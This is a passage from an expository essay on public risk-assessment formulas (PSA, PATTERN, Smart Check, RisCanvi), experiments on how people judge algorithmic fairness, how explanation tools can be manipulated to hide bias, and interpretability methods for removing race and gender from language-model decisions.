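| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A published table then converts the total, from 0 to 13, into the final score. A 22-year-old with a pending charge and no record has 5 points, which gives a final score of 4. At 23, the same person would have 3 points and a final score of 3. Anyone can work this out on paper, so nobody has had to reconstruct the PSA from its scores as Rudin and colleagues did with COMPAS.

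Reading the formula also gives people something definite to argue about. A pending charge adds three points, as many as a felony conviction and a sentence to incarceration combined, although no court has yet decided whether the person is guilty of it. Someone who puts great weight on the presumption of innocence may object to this, and someone who only wants to forecast arrests may answer that pending charges forecast them well, even though both agree completely about what the tool does.

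The formula also produces only the scores. Each place that adopts the PSA has to write its own "release conditions matrix", a local policy that matches scores to conditions such as regular reporting. San Francisco's version overrides the scores for certain charges. Two people with the same score can therefore face different conditions in different counties, and a critic has to read the local policy to find out why.

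In July 2018 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights released *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, which announced a joint statement against adopting risk tools as a substitute for ending money bail. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018) replied the next day. It agreed that tools should be transparent, that communities should have a say in them, and that independent researchers should validate them regularly. But it objected to the coalition's description of the tools as a way to "defer the responsibility" of deciding whom to detain, because judges can consider the scores or ignore them, according to the foundation. Whether judges defer to the scores in practice is an empirical dispute that studying judges would settle.

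The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the number of unconvicted people in jail, had encouraged courts to adopt risk tools and had specifically recommended transparent ones. But in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (February 2020), it rejected them all, "regardless of their science, brand, or age", because they derive from data that reflect structural racism. The institute had long opposed using the tools to decide on detention, and it now also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring.

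Its reasons had little to do with what was in any formula. Some places that adopted the institute's programme had released many more people and many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both. The institute concluded that where reform worked, the cause was a commitment to jailing fewer people. Knowing more about the PSA's weights could not have answered this objection, which applies to every tool built on the same records. But the objection rests largely on claims that evidence could test, such as whether a risk tool makes a court's racial disparities better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

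In *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, published that November, the Pretrial Justice Institute added that the tools cannot accurately predict flight or violent crime, and that they label people "risky" even when their odds of success are high. Data from New Mexico are relevant to both criticisms. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) followed 10,872 felony cases in two of the state's judicial districts. In the lowest risk category for missing court, 90 percent of people appeared, compared with 48.5 percent in the highest. In the lowest risk category for new criminal activity, 92 percent of people had none, compared with about 60 percent in the highest. The violence flag was less accurate.

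The scores separate people by risk, but most of those with the worst new-arrest score were not arrested or charged again before their case ended. A judge may see a 40 percent chance of a new arrest as very high, while a defence lawyer may say that her client will probably not be arrested again. Both would be reading the number correctly, but they disagree about how likely a new offence must be before the state may restrict someone who has not been convicted.

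Defenders of the tools think opponents abandoned the tools too early. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2022), Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that scientific evidence does not support the fear that the tools increase detention and widen racial disparities. If they are right, much of the institute's case fails, though its objection to labelling people by their odds remains.

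The New Mexico study also shows that an outcome criterion can be impossible to check even when the formula is published online. Race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6 percent of the sample, so Severson and colleagues could not compare the tool's performance between racial groups. Earlier research they review found no statistically significant differences in predictive validity by race in Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, but found some differences in Kentucky. Checking whether the PSA has equal error rates across racial groups in Santa Fe would require the jail to keep better records of race and ethnicity.

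The tool has outlasted the campaign against it. More than 50 jurisdictions had adopted it by early 2023, according to Good Morning America, and 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts were using it by December 2025. Severson and colleagues recommended that the state keep it and that judges receive more information about how uncertain its predictions are. The Pretrial Justice Institute's statement had not reduced the disagreement between the two sides, but neither side was asking for the formula.

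### PATTERN in the federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Bureau of Prisons to assess prisoners' risk of recidivism. The Bureau uses PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Eligible prisoners with a low enough rating can use credits earned in prison programmes to leave earlier, so a few points can delay a prisoner's release by months.

The First Step Act requires the Attorney General to review, validate and publicly release its risk assessment system every year, according to the Department of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*. The department's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* lists the weight and points for each item and the cutoffs between minimum, low, medium and high risk. The tool uses 15 variables, as the US District Court for the District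 of Maryland explained in a 2025 ruling. Some are fixed, such as criminal history, and others can change in prison, such as misconduct and completed programmes. The tool has separate scales for men and women, and for general and violent recidivism. General recidivism means a new arrest or a return to federal prison within three years of release, while the violent scale counts only arrests for suspected violence.

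Publication let critics examine each item. Six months after the original design, the department issued an update, *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), which dropped two items, age at first conviction and voluntary surrender. Voluntary surrender gave credit to people who had reported to prison by themselves, which a person can do only if a judge has left them free until then. Both items could carry earlier racial disparities into the score, the first through policing and the second through bail. The open formula allowed people to find possible proxies for race and have them removed, as advocates of transparency hope.

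A public formula also lets a prisoner say exactly what he thinks is wrong with his score. Glenn Rodríguez found the mistake on his COMPAS form but could not show that it had changed the result. A man in the federal prison at Sheridan, Oregon, could point to the item he disputed. The Bureau had counted his conviction for illegally possessing a gun as a violent offence, and he told a US District Court that this kept him from benefiting from his credits. The court denied his petition. He and the Bureau agreed on how many points a violent offence adds but disagreed over whether possessing a gun is a violent offence, which a published table of points can't settle.

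The government's own yearly reports also contain evidence against the tool. PATTERN predicts fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.79 in the 2021 report, compared with about 0.7 for COMPAS. But in its fourth revalidation, in August 2024, the Department of Justice noted that the two previous reports had found both strong prediction in all five racial and ethnic groups studied and evidence of "differential prediction", which is a failure of calibration.

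According to the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, some of PATTERN's general scales overpredict reoffending by black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, while some of its violence scales underpredict it for black prisoners and for Native American men. The answer to whether PATTERN is biased against black prisoners therefore depends on which kind of scale is used.

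The difficulty is deciding what to do about these findings, since nobody disputes them for lack of access to the formula. The department could convert points into risk levels separately for each group, which would improve calibration but make a prisoner's race an input. Or it could remove more items that correlate with race and accept weaker predictions. An analyst can use the published weights to work out how each option would change the scores, but not to decide whether a calibrated tool that uses race is preferable to a less calibrated one that ignores it. Hedden described this conflict with his unlabelled coins.

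The institute said that its consultants were working to reduce or eliminate the differences. The department had meanwhile rebuilt the tool and formally adopted the current version, 1.3, in April 2022. *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), a Federal Bureau of Prisons policy dated 7 May, still requires risk assessments. In *Federal Prisons* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Bureau had not carried out all assessments on time, partly because of trouble with its technology. The deadline is 28 days for a first assessment and 90 or 180 days for later ones. GAO made six recommendations, several about collecting better data, and the Bureau accepted them all.

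### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a fair and explainable tool, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that a caseworker should investigate for errors or fraud. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the project, for which the city had given them versions of the model.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds the inputs' contributions to get a score. Each curve shows how much each value of an input raises or lowers the score, so an official can see why an application scored high. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets and any earlier benefit claims. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

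They also chose a definition of fairness in advance, which few agencies do. Because being investigated is a burden, they decided that *wrongful* investigations should fall evenly on different groups. This is close to ProPublica's concern with false positives. The first model failed the test because it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The team then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others during training, and the gap largely closed on the historical data.

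In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at picking out the right applications. The city ended the project late that year and left the work to its caseworkers.

The reversal shows a limit of explainable models. The curves showed how each input affected a score, but how often the model would wrongly flag women also depended on who applied that spring and on their circumstances. Running a good description of the new applicants through the open formula could have shown in advance which groups the model would flag more often, though finding out which flags were wrong required investigating people.

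The city's Participation Council, which speaks for people on benefits, opposed Smart Check for another reason. It objected to treating people who ask for help as possible fraudsters. Neither equal rates of wrongful suspicion nor a more accurate model would have met that objection. Officials who wanted to catch errors before paying out could accept every fact the council cited and still want some kind of check.

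The city abandoned Smart Check after the tool failed a test that its designers had set. They had agreed on the criterion before they saw the results, so nobody could defend the tool against bad results by switching to another measure. The council and the city never resolved their dispute in this way.

### RisCanvi and the choice among similar models

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates the risk that a released prisoner will return to prison for a new crime within five years. Staff consider the result when they advise on parole and prison conditions. RisCanvi is only partly open. Its 43 factors and its method, logistic regression, are public, but Singh and Castillo (2026) note in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that neither prisoners nor the staff who assess them can typically see the scoring rule of such tools.

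Their study is about a problem that would remain even if everyone could see the formula. Many formulas may predict about equally well. If they disagree about a particular prisoner, his rating depends on which one the prison chose. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. A prisoner who read the chosen formula could learn how it produced his rating, but not that an equally good formula would have rated him low.

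Accuracy alone only weakly limits how often such models disagree. Suppose three models are each wrong about a third of prisoners. They always agree if they are wrong about the same people, but if each is wrong about a different third, one model disagrees with the other two about every prisoner, and two models chosen at random agree only a third of the time. In general, when r out of K models are wrong about someone, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Singh and Castillo use this count to prove a lower bound on agreement, which is about 54 percent for 78 models that are wrong 35 percent of the time.

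The researchers assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and searched for simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points, as the PSA does. They required that a worse answer never lower a prisoner's score, so that progress in prison could not count against him. They also looked for models with similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They found 78 models of nearly equal accuracy and compared the models' predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019.

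Two of these models chosen at random gave the same person the same prediction 91 percent of the time. For nearly 70 percent of people, all 78 agreed. The remaining 30 percent tended to be close to the cutoff. The models disagreed much less than they could have in the worst case, and less than earlier studies had reported for COMPAS data. This may be partly because the extra requirements had already excluded many unusual models. For a prisoner in the 30 percent, the prediction still depends on which model the prison picks.

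The weights varied far more than the predictions. A factor could carry many points in one model and almost none in another, yet both would usually classify the same people as high risk. So even a prisoner whom every model classifies as high risk could receive different explanations from different models, each correct for its own model. If he wants to know what to change to lower his risk, he has no obvious reason to trust one explanation over another.

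Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns him. A prisoner then counts as high risk only if every model rates him high risk. They cite the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and compare the policy to an automatic successful appeal. The table shows their results for people released in 2019, with approximate headcounts calculated from the published rates.

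| Method | Wrongly flagged, among those who did not return | Missed, among those who returned | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as used now | 5.2% (69 people) | 84.3% (460) | 71.5% |
| A single new scoring system, on average | 43.0% (574) | 17.0% (93) | 64.6% |
| Lowest score among the 78 models | 27.8% (371) | 31.1% (170) | 71.2% |

The policy favours prisoners compared with a single new system, but it would wrongly flag about 300 more people than RisCanvi, the tool Catalonia uses now, and miss about 290 fewer. The number of correct predictions would be almost the same. Singh and Castillo count this as a large improvement because they judge the models mainly by *balanced accuracy*, which averages the success rates among people who returned to prison and those who did not. RisCanvi scores 55.3 percent on that measure and the new policy 70.6. The policy also shrinks the largest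 gap in false positive rates between groups from 7.5 points to 0.5. But a defence lawyer could reasonably prefer RisCanvi because it rarely raises a false alarm, and the principle of favouring the accused seems to support that choice.

One may also object that the policy judges different prisoners by different formulas. Singh and Castillo accept this but answer that each rating still comes from one readable scoring system, which would not be true if the prison averaged the models. They also accept that their policy misses more people who go on to reoffend than a single new model would.

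RisCanvi remains in use. An outside audit in 2024 found that it misses many people who reoffend and that its false positive rates differ between Spanish nationals and foreigners, and recommended replacing it with a more complicated model. Singh and Castillo found that their simple systems predicted about as well as that model, so Catalonia would gain little by giving up a readable formula. They also cite press reports that, in several cases, prosecutors opposed parole by citing a prisoner's original high rating after prison staff had lowered it and explained why. A new formula would not fix that problem.

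### How far the comparison goes

These cases show that people fight over risk tools even when the formulas are public. One clear example is enough to establish this, and the PSA's formula was public when the Pretrial Justice Institute turned against it. It is much harder to say how much difference making a formula public makes.

These tools were not made public at random. A city that publishes its model may also take more care in building it, so a good result could come from that care rather than from openness. Selection can also make open tools look worse. Journalists could examine Smart Check closely because Amsterdam cooperated, while a city that refuses every request may never face such a story. An open tool that worked without controversy would be unlikely to attract a study, so the well-known open tools are probably disputed more often than open tools in general.

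The PSA is also a poor control for COMPAS, because the two disputes were not independent. The civil rights coalition published its statement two years after *Machine Bias* and objected to risk tools in general. Some of the distrust of the PSA may have begun with COMPAS's secret formula. If every tool's formula had been public from the beginning, the opposition might have been weaker.

Publishing the formulas changed what people argued about. The PSA and PATTERN have produced no disputes comparable to those over what goes into a COMPAS score. Critics of PATTERN got two suspect items removed within months, and the government's own reports describe where its scores are misleading. Supporters of transparency can fairly claim these as successes, although the wider disputes continued.

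Some of the remaining opposition was to prediction itself. The Participation Council did not want an algorithm to screen welfare applicants for fraud, and the Pretrial Justice Institute did not want courts to restrict people's freedom based on a statistical score. These critics would have opposed a secret tool too, so their opposition to an open one isn't evidence that openness fails to reassure undecided people.

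### Official guidance in 2026

The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, convened a task force under a former chief justice of Texas. *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), the council's guide for agencies considering an AI system, advises them to assess how easily people can interpret the system. It also allows them to put an opaque system in a higher risk class because its errors are harder to detect.

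But any tool that influences release, sentencing or parole is likely to count as "substantial risk" rather than fall in the lower class, even if its formula is readable. The PSA would therefore qualify despite its one-page formula. An agency that wants to use such a tool should have independent experts test it, set up an advisory committee from the affected communities, and make sure people can challenge decisions. According to the glossary, definitions of fairness "may conflict". The task force asks agencies to investigate differences in performance between groups, but the main steps of its guide do not specify which measure should prevail.

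*Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces three worked examples that the task force added in September, including one on tools that classify state prisoners. The examples apply the guide to hypothetical agencies and, by design, neither endorse nor reject any product.

The Law Commission of Ontario published *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) in October, after what it calls Canada's first comprehensive study of the subject. The commission's 29 recommendations, summarised in its *Project Overview*, include a public register of AI systems, standard risk assessments, provincial legislation and a dedicated supervisory body. The commission also wants accused people and their lawyers to have real access to justice in cases that involve AI. A defendant can learn from a register that a system exists, but he also needs a lawyer with the time and knowledge to contest its assessment of him.

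The American task force goes further on the objection that the Pretrial Justice Institute and Amsterdam's Participation Council had raised. It says that before an agency adopts a substantial-risk system, the agency should formally examine alternatives that use no AI and record why the system is preferable despite its risks. A county considering the PSA would therefore compare it with measures the institute favours, such as issuing more citations instead of making arrests, or helping people with transport to court.

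## Experiments on how explanations change fairness judgments

Experiments can show how much openness changes people's minds more directly than the history of open risk tools can. Researchers decide what each participant learns about a model, ask whether the model is fair, and compare the answers. If the dispute over COMPAS was mostly about secrecy, people who learn the same facts about a model should agree more about whether it is fair.

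### Four explanations of one model

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) recruited 160 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge a recidivism model that the researchers had built from Broward County records. The model's inputs were a defendant's race, age band, degree of charge, number of prior convictions, and whether the defendant had any juvenile convictions.

Unlike COMPAS, this model took race as an input. In one version the weight on being black was 0.177, which raises a predicted probability near 50 percent by about four points. That can change the prediction only for defendants close to the cutoff, and the researchers found 23 such people in their test data. For a second version they altered the training data to reduce the bias, and the weight fell to −0.036.

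Each participant judged six defendants, two of whom would have received a different prediction from the first version if their race had been different. With each prediction came one of four kinds of explanation:

- An influence explanation showed the weight of each input as a row of plus or minus signs.
- A demographic explanation gave, for each characteristic, the share of people in the training data who had the predicted outcome.
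- A sensitivity explanation listed the changes to the defendant's details that would reverse the prediction.
- A case explanation reported how many people in the training data had identical details, and what share of them had the predicted outcome.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly. On average, they gave higher ratings to the version with less racial bias and lower ratings to predictions that depended on race. Sensitivity and case explanations, which deal with a single prediction, made that difference easier to see than explanations of the whole model did. A sensitivity explanation could show directly that a man called Nolan would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white.

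The reaction to that sentence depended on what participants thought about using race. About a third considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime. They rated the more biased version no lower than the other one, and learning that race had decided a case did not lower their ratings. It significantly lowered everyone else's ratings, so the same true fact about the model moved the two groups further apart.

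The evidence for this pattern is fairly thin. Only about 20 people saw each combination of model and explanation, and the special effect of sensitivity explanations reached statistical significance only after the researchers accounted for participants' views about race. They also asked about those views at the end, so the explanations may have influenced what the paper calls "prior positions".

Some participants judged a process that the model did not use. Case explanations received the lowest fairness ratings, though by a margin that was only marginally significant, and one person complained that the defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals". The model had reached its prediction by adding up weights, and the comparison was only a way of justifying the result. In 16 percent of the test data it was a poor justification, because fewer than half of the identical people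 had the predicted outcome.

People's reasons for accepting race as an input were also partly empirical. One participant wrote that predictions without it "may not accurately reflect the reality", which is a claim about what predicts crime. Someone who holds that view might drop it after seeing that race does not make the predictions more accurate.

### Disagreement about the inputs

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) had earlier tried to find out how much disagreement comes from factual beliefs of this kind. They surveyed 576 Americans, 196 from Mechanical Turk and 380 from a panel chosen to resemble the population, and asked whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire in deciding on bail. The table gives the answers from Mechanical Turk, leaving out neutral ones.

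| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
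| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

People came close to consensus on only two of the ten, and the panel agreed even less. The survey told participants that the program took all ten into account. But according to equivant, most of the questionnaire is not used to calculate the risk score, so publishing the formula might have removed some of these objections.

Participants also rated each input on eight properties, including whether it was reliable, relevant and private, whether people could control it, whether it caused them to break bail, and whether it resulted from belonging to a protected group. The researchers then trained a single statistical model to predict from a person's eight ratings whether that person would call the input fair. The model was right 88 percent of the time for the Mechanical Turk sample and 87 percent for the panel. Always guessing the majority view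 of each input in the table would be right about 72 percent of the time.

One model worked for nearly everyone, so people seem to weigh the eight properties similarly and differ mainly over which inputs have them. They disagreed most about causes, such as whether a dangerous neighbourhood leads someone to break bail. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that better data on these questions might bring fairness judgments closer together. If so, many apparent disputes about the criterion are disagreements about facts that research could settle.

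This is probably the best evidence for optimism in these experiments, but the properties are not all factual. Relevance had by far the strongest effect, with each extra point on a seven-point scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" answer by 2.47. A person who calls school grades irrelevant to bail may mean that grades don't predict missed court dates, or that courts shouldn't hold grades against anyone, which no data could refute. People who dislike an input may also rate it unfavorably on every property. A separate group who were never asked about fairness gave nearly the same ratings, so the fairness question did little to distort them, but moral views could still have shaped both groups' ratings.

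### Which measure people choose

The eight properties concern inputs, but ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about results. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tested which measure of results best fits people's sense of discrimination. They showed 100 Mechanical Turk workers pictures of ten defendants, marked by race and sex, along with what each had done and what two algorithms had predicted. Each participant said which algorithm was more discriminatory and why. A program chose each new comparison based on earlier answers, so it needed at most 20 to identify the measure a person seemed to follow. Another 100 people did the same for predictions of skin cancer.

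| Measure that best matched the person's choices | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had expected people to focus on error rates in the crime scenario, as ProPublica's article had. Instead, most people followed demographic parity, a standard that compares only the predictions each group receives and that neither side had defended in 2016.

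The task may partly explain the agreement, because counting labels by colour is easier than comparing each label with what the person did. Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove that difficulty by showing the calculated disparities to 20 more people in each scenario. Demographic parity still matched 17 of the 20 for crime but only 9 of the 20 for cancer, although the paper calls both majorities. When the researchers removed demographic parity from the list and added other measures, such as equal false positive rates, they could not confidently match most participants with any measure.

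Participants also didn't have to trade accuracy for equality in these comparisons, because the two algorithms were always equally accurate overall. In a separate question, people chose between three algorithms whose accuracy fell from 94 to 86 percent as the gap between men and women closed. They gave more weight to accuracy when a mistake could shorten a patient's life than when it concerned the flu. How well people understand a fairness criterion may also affect whether they favor it. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people who understood demographic parity better sometimes liked it less.

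Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, made the trade-off between fairness criteria explicit. Each of their 502 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, compared two models for deciding on bail. One model treated black and white defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another, and the second model did the reverse. The respects studied were accuracy, false positive rates, the share of defendants granted bail, and whether the model used race. The researchers took some of the figures from ProPublica's analysis and invented the rest.

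In one comparison, the first model wrongly denied bail to 35 percent of each group, but its decisions were correct for 79 percent of one group and 53 percent of the other. The second model's decisions were correct for 61 percent of each group, but it wrongly denied bail to 45 percent of one and 24 percent of the other. Between 54 and 57 percent of participants, depending on which race was worse off, preferred the first model, which had equal false positive rates. Only 15 to 18 percent preferred the second, which had equal accuracy, and the rest were unsure. Harrison and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the anger over COMPAS. The comparison does not closely match that dispute, because Northpointe defended equal predictive values, which are not the same as equal accuracy.

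This was the clearest preference in the study. Harrison and colleagues tested each of the six pairings in two versions, one with each race at a disadvantage. Nine of the twelve versions produced no significant preference, and in each of those at least 24 percent of participants favoured each side. They conclude that a developer who surveys the public is unlikely to find a consensus.

Their results also conflict with Srivastava and colleagues' earlier finding that participants favored demographic parity. When white defendants were worse off, 47 percent of participants preferred equal false positive rates and 16 percent preferred equal shares granted bail. When black defendants were worse off, participants showed no significant preference. Harrison and colleagues think the two studies' results may differ because they used bar charts, while Srivastava and colleagues used pictures of individuals.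 If presentation can change which measure people prefer, many participants probably had no settled view.

Many participants also had complaints that choosing either model would not resolve. About 39 percent said at least one of their models had little or no bias but was at most somewhat fair. One of them explained that a model which wrongly denied bail to 35 percent of both races treated the races equally but made too many mistakes. Participants significantly preferred a human judge to either model in eight of the twelve versions, and they did not significantly prefer a model in any version.

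Other participants rejected what the researchers told them. After reading that a model had no information about race, one replied, "It states that race is not a factor, but clearly it is". The participant inferred this from the gap in bail rates. They were wrong about the model's inputs but may have been right to suspect proxies for race, which the instructions deliberately did not mention.

New facts can also divide people who used to agree. Harrison and colleagues cite a survey in which only about a fifth of respondents thought it was fair to use race in predicting recidivism. When the question included the statement that using race would make the predictions more accurate, 42 percent thought it was fair, a fairly even split.

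### Where a gap comes from

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested how learning why a model might work better for one group affects people's fairness judgments. They asked 85 people, most with some knowledge of machine learning, about a hospital program that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In a typical question, a model trained only on Race A was 88 percent accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78 percent accurate. Participants then rated three final systems: one that was 88 percent accurate for both races, one that was 83 percent accurate for both, and one that was 88 percent accurate for Race A and 78 percent accurate for Race B.

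When participants had no information about the separate models, or knew that the models were equally accurate, they preferred systems that treated both races equally. When the separate models differed by ten points in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the difference. This is odd, since 88 percent accuracy for everyone would have helped Race B without harming Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point for judging the final system.

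The amount of training data also mattered. When the race with better results had three or twenty times as much data, participants did not clearly favour any one system. When it had better results despite having less data, they more often favoured keeping the gap. They seem to have inferred that a shortage of data could not explain the gap, so cancer must be harder to detect in the other group. Like the respondents who rated the COMPAS inputs, they wanted to know the cause of a difference before judging it. People who disagree about whether policing or behaviour explains Broward's arrest rates might therefore disagree about COMPAS even if they share a standard of fairness.

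Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers removed others who rushed, gave nearly identical ratings throughout, or answered repeated questions inconsistently. The remaining 85 were probably more careful and more certain of their views than the general public.

Explanations can also raise fairness ratings even if they reveal little about whether a decision was right. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports an experiment in which 4,250 participants rated public decisions as fairer when they came with reasons. Giving reasons is therefore useful to an agency that wants people to accept its decisions, but the agency could give reasons for bad decisions too.

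### Samples, stakes and majorities

The participants in these studies are mostly Americans answering questions online. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies, of which 23 were conducted in the United States, one in South Korea and one in China. Eleven concerned criminal justice. Mechanical Turk workers also differ from other Americans. In the study by Srivastava and colleagues, 74 percent of them were liberals, compared with 33 percent of the population.

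The participants also had no personal stake in the outcome, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that people might choose differently if an algorithm could be used on them. The surveys were short, with a median of 14 minutes in the bail study, and participants answered alone, without having to defend their choices to someone who had chosen the opposite. The results are therefore weak evidence of what people would think after a long argument.

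A larger and more representative sample would still leave a philosophical problem. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this kind of research treats people as good judges of what is fair and uses their answers as a "ground truth" for testing mathematical definitions of fairness. But a majority might well condemn Hedden's coin predictor, which violates demographic parity, even though it wrongs nobody.

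Knowing how a system works doesn't provide a moral argument for its fairness criterion. In *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, Souverain and Égré (2024) explain why their program for correcting bias tends to equalise error rates, but they have to argue separately that error rates are the right thing to equalise.

### Explanations that are wrong

All of this assumes that the explanation is true, and people often trust explanation tools more than that assumption warrants. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that explainable AI "strongly supports" fairness. One of its examples is a study of juvenile recidivism in which an explanation tool called LIME showed that the models relied largely on facts about a young person that do not change. *Beyond XAI* (2023) notes that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that discuss explainability also discuss fairness, but reports that many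 critics think the tools are inadequate for detecting bias. Most tools used to look for bias in language software rank inputs by importance, and a low rank for race does not show whether the model uses proxies for race or has different error rates across racial groups.

LIME explains a prediction by making altered copies of a case and fitting a simple formula to the model's answers for them. SHAP, another popular tool, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Neither has to read the model's internal calculations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite 2020 work by Slack, Hilgard and others showing that a developer can make both tools produce a fair-looking explanation of a model that discriminates, which researchers call *fairwashing*.

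An example from car insurance shows how such a deception can work. Insurers often give regulators *partial dependence plots*, which show how the average prediction changes with one input, such as the driver's age. Huang and Hooker, describing research they published with Xin in 2025, explain that the software draws each point by giving every customer the same age and averaging the model's predictions. Some of the resulting customers could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of driving experience.

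Suppose an insurer has 100 customers. Forty are aged 20 and have driven for two years, fifty are aged 50 and have driven for thirty, and ten are aged 50 and have driven for two. The model sets premiums at $1,000 for age 20 and $600 for age 50, regardless of experience, and the plot shows the difference. The insurer then changes the model so that a 20-year-old with thirty years of experience would pay $200. No such customer exists, so nobody's premium changes. But to calculate the plotted average for age 20, the software sets everyone's age to 20. Half of the records have thirty years of experience, so the average becomes (50 × $1,000 + 50 × $200) ÷ 100 = $600, the same as for age 50. The plot no longer shows a difference, although 20-year-olds still pay $400 more than 50-year-olds with the same two years of experience.

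Huang and Hooker found that one can hide discrimination this way while leaving predictions for real policyholders largely unchanged. They recommend comparing what groups of real customers pay, much as ProPublica compared what happened to real defendants.

An explanation can also mislead unintentionally. Many tools explain a complicated model by training a simple one to imitate it, and the simple model may imitate it more closely for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested four explanation methods on four datasets, including one on recidivism. The quality of the imitation differed between groups by up to 7 percent, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21 percent below the average.

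They also proved that such differences distort the apparent fairness of the original model. COMPAS rated 59 percent of black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants higher risk, a gap of 24 points. A simple imitation that gave this rating to 53 and 37 percent would be six points too low for black defendants and two points too high for white defendants. A reader who trusted it would think the gap was only 16 points.

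Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that tools which explain a finished model from outside are "structurally incapable" of certifying that its reasoning is fair. Even if they are right, their argument does not apply to someone who can read the formula or check every possible input. The recidivism model that Dodge and colleagues built allows only 200 defendants (two races, five age bands, two degrees of charge, five ranges of prior convictions, and juvenile convictions or none). An auditor could run all of them in a moment and find every case in which race changes the prediction. The sentence about Nolan would pass that check, but participants who saw nothing wrong with using race would still have no reason to object.

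## Experiments inside language models: finding and removing the use of race and gender

Unlike the small recidivism model that Dodge and colleagues built, a language model that screens job applications accepts any text, so an auditor can't try every input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead find the part of the model's computation that represents a candidate's race, change it while leaving the rest alone, and see whether the decision changes. This test suits a process criterion, such as the rule that race must not influence a decision.

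### From activations to a direction for race

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activations*. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. For example, points for text about women may lie further along some direction than those for text about men.

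Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for directions of this kind for race and gender. They ran a model on short invented scenarios that differed in the race or gender of the person described, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They then divided each number in the difference by how much that activation usually varies, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction u.

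The inner product ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far a point v lies along u. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. The edit replaces v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Suppose tokens from scenarios about white people average 4 along the race direction and tokens from scenarios about black people average 2, so that b = 3. The edit then moves a token at 2.3 and a token at 4.1 to 3, without changing their components at right angles to u. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender at every token and every layer. They had first tried setting the position to zero, but that badly impaired the Gemma-3 models, perhaps because zero can lie far outside the usual range, as it does in this example.

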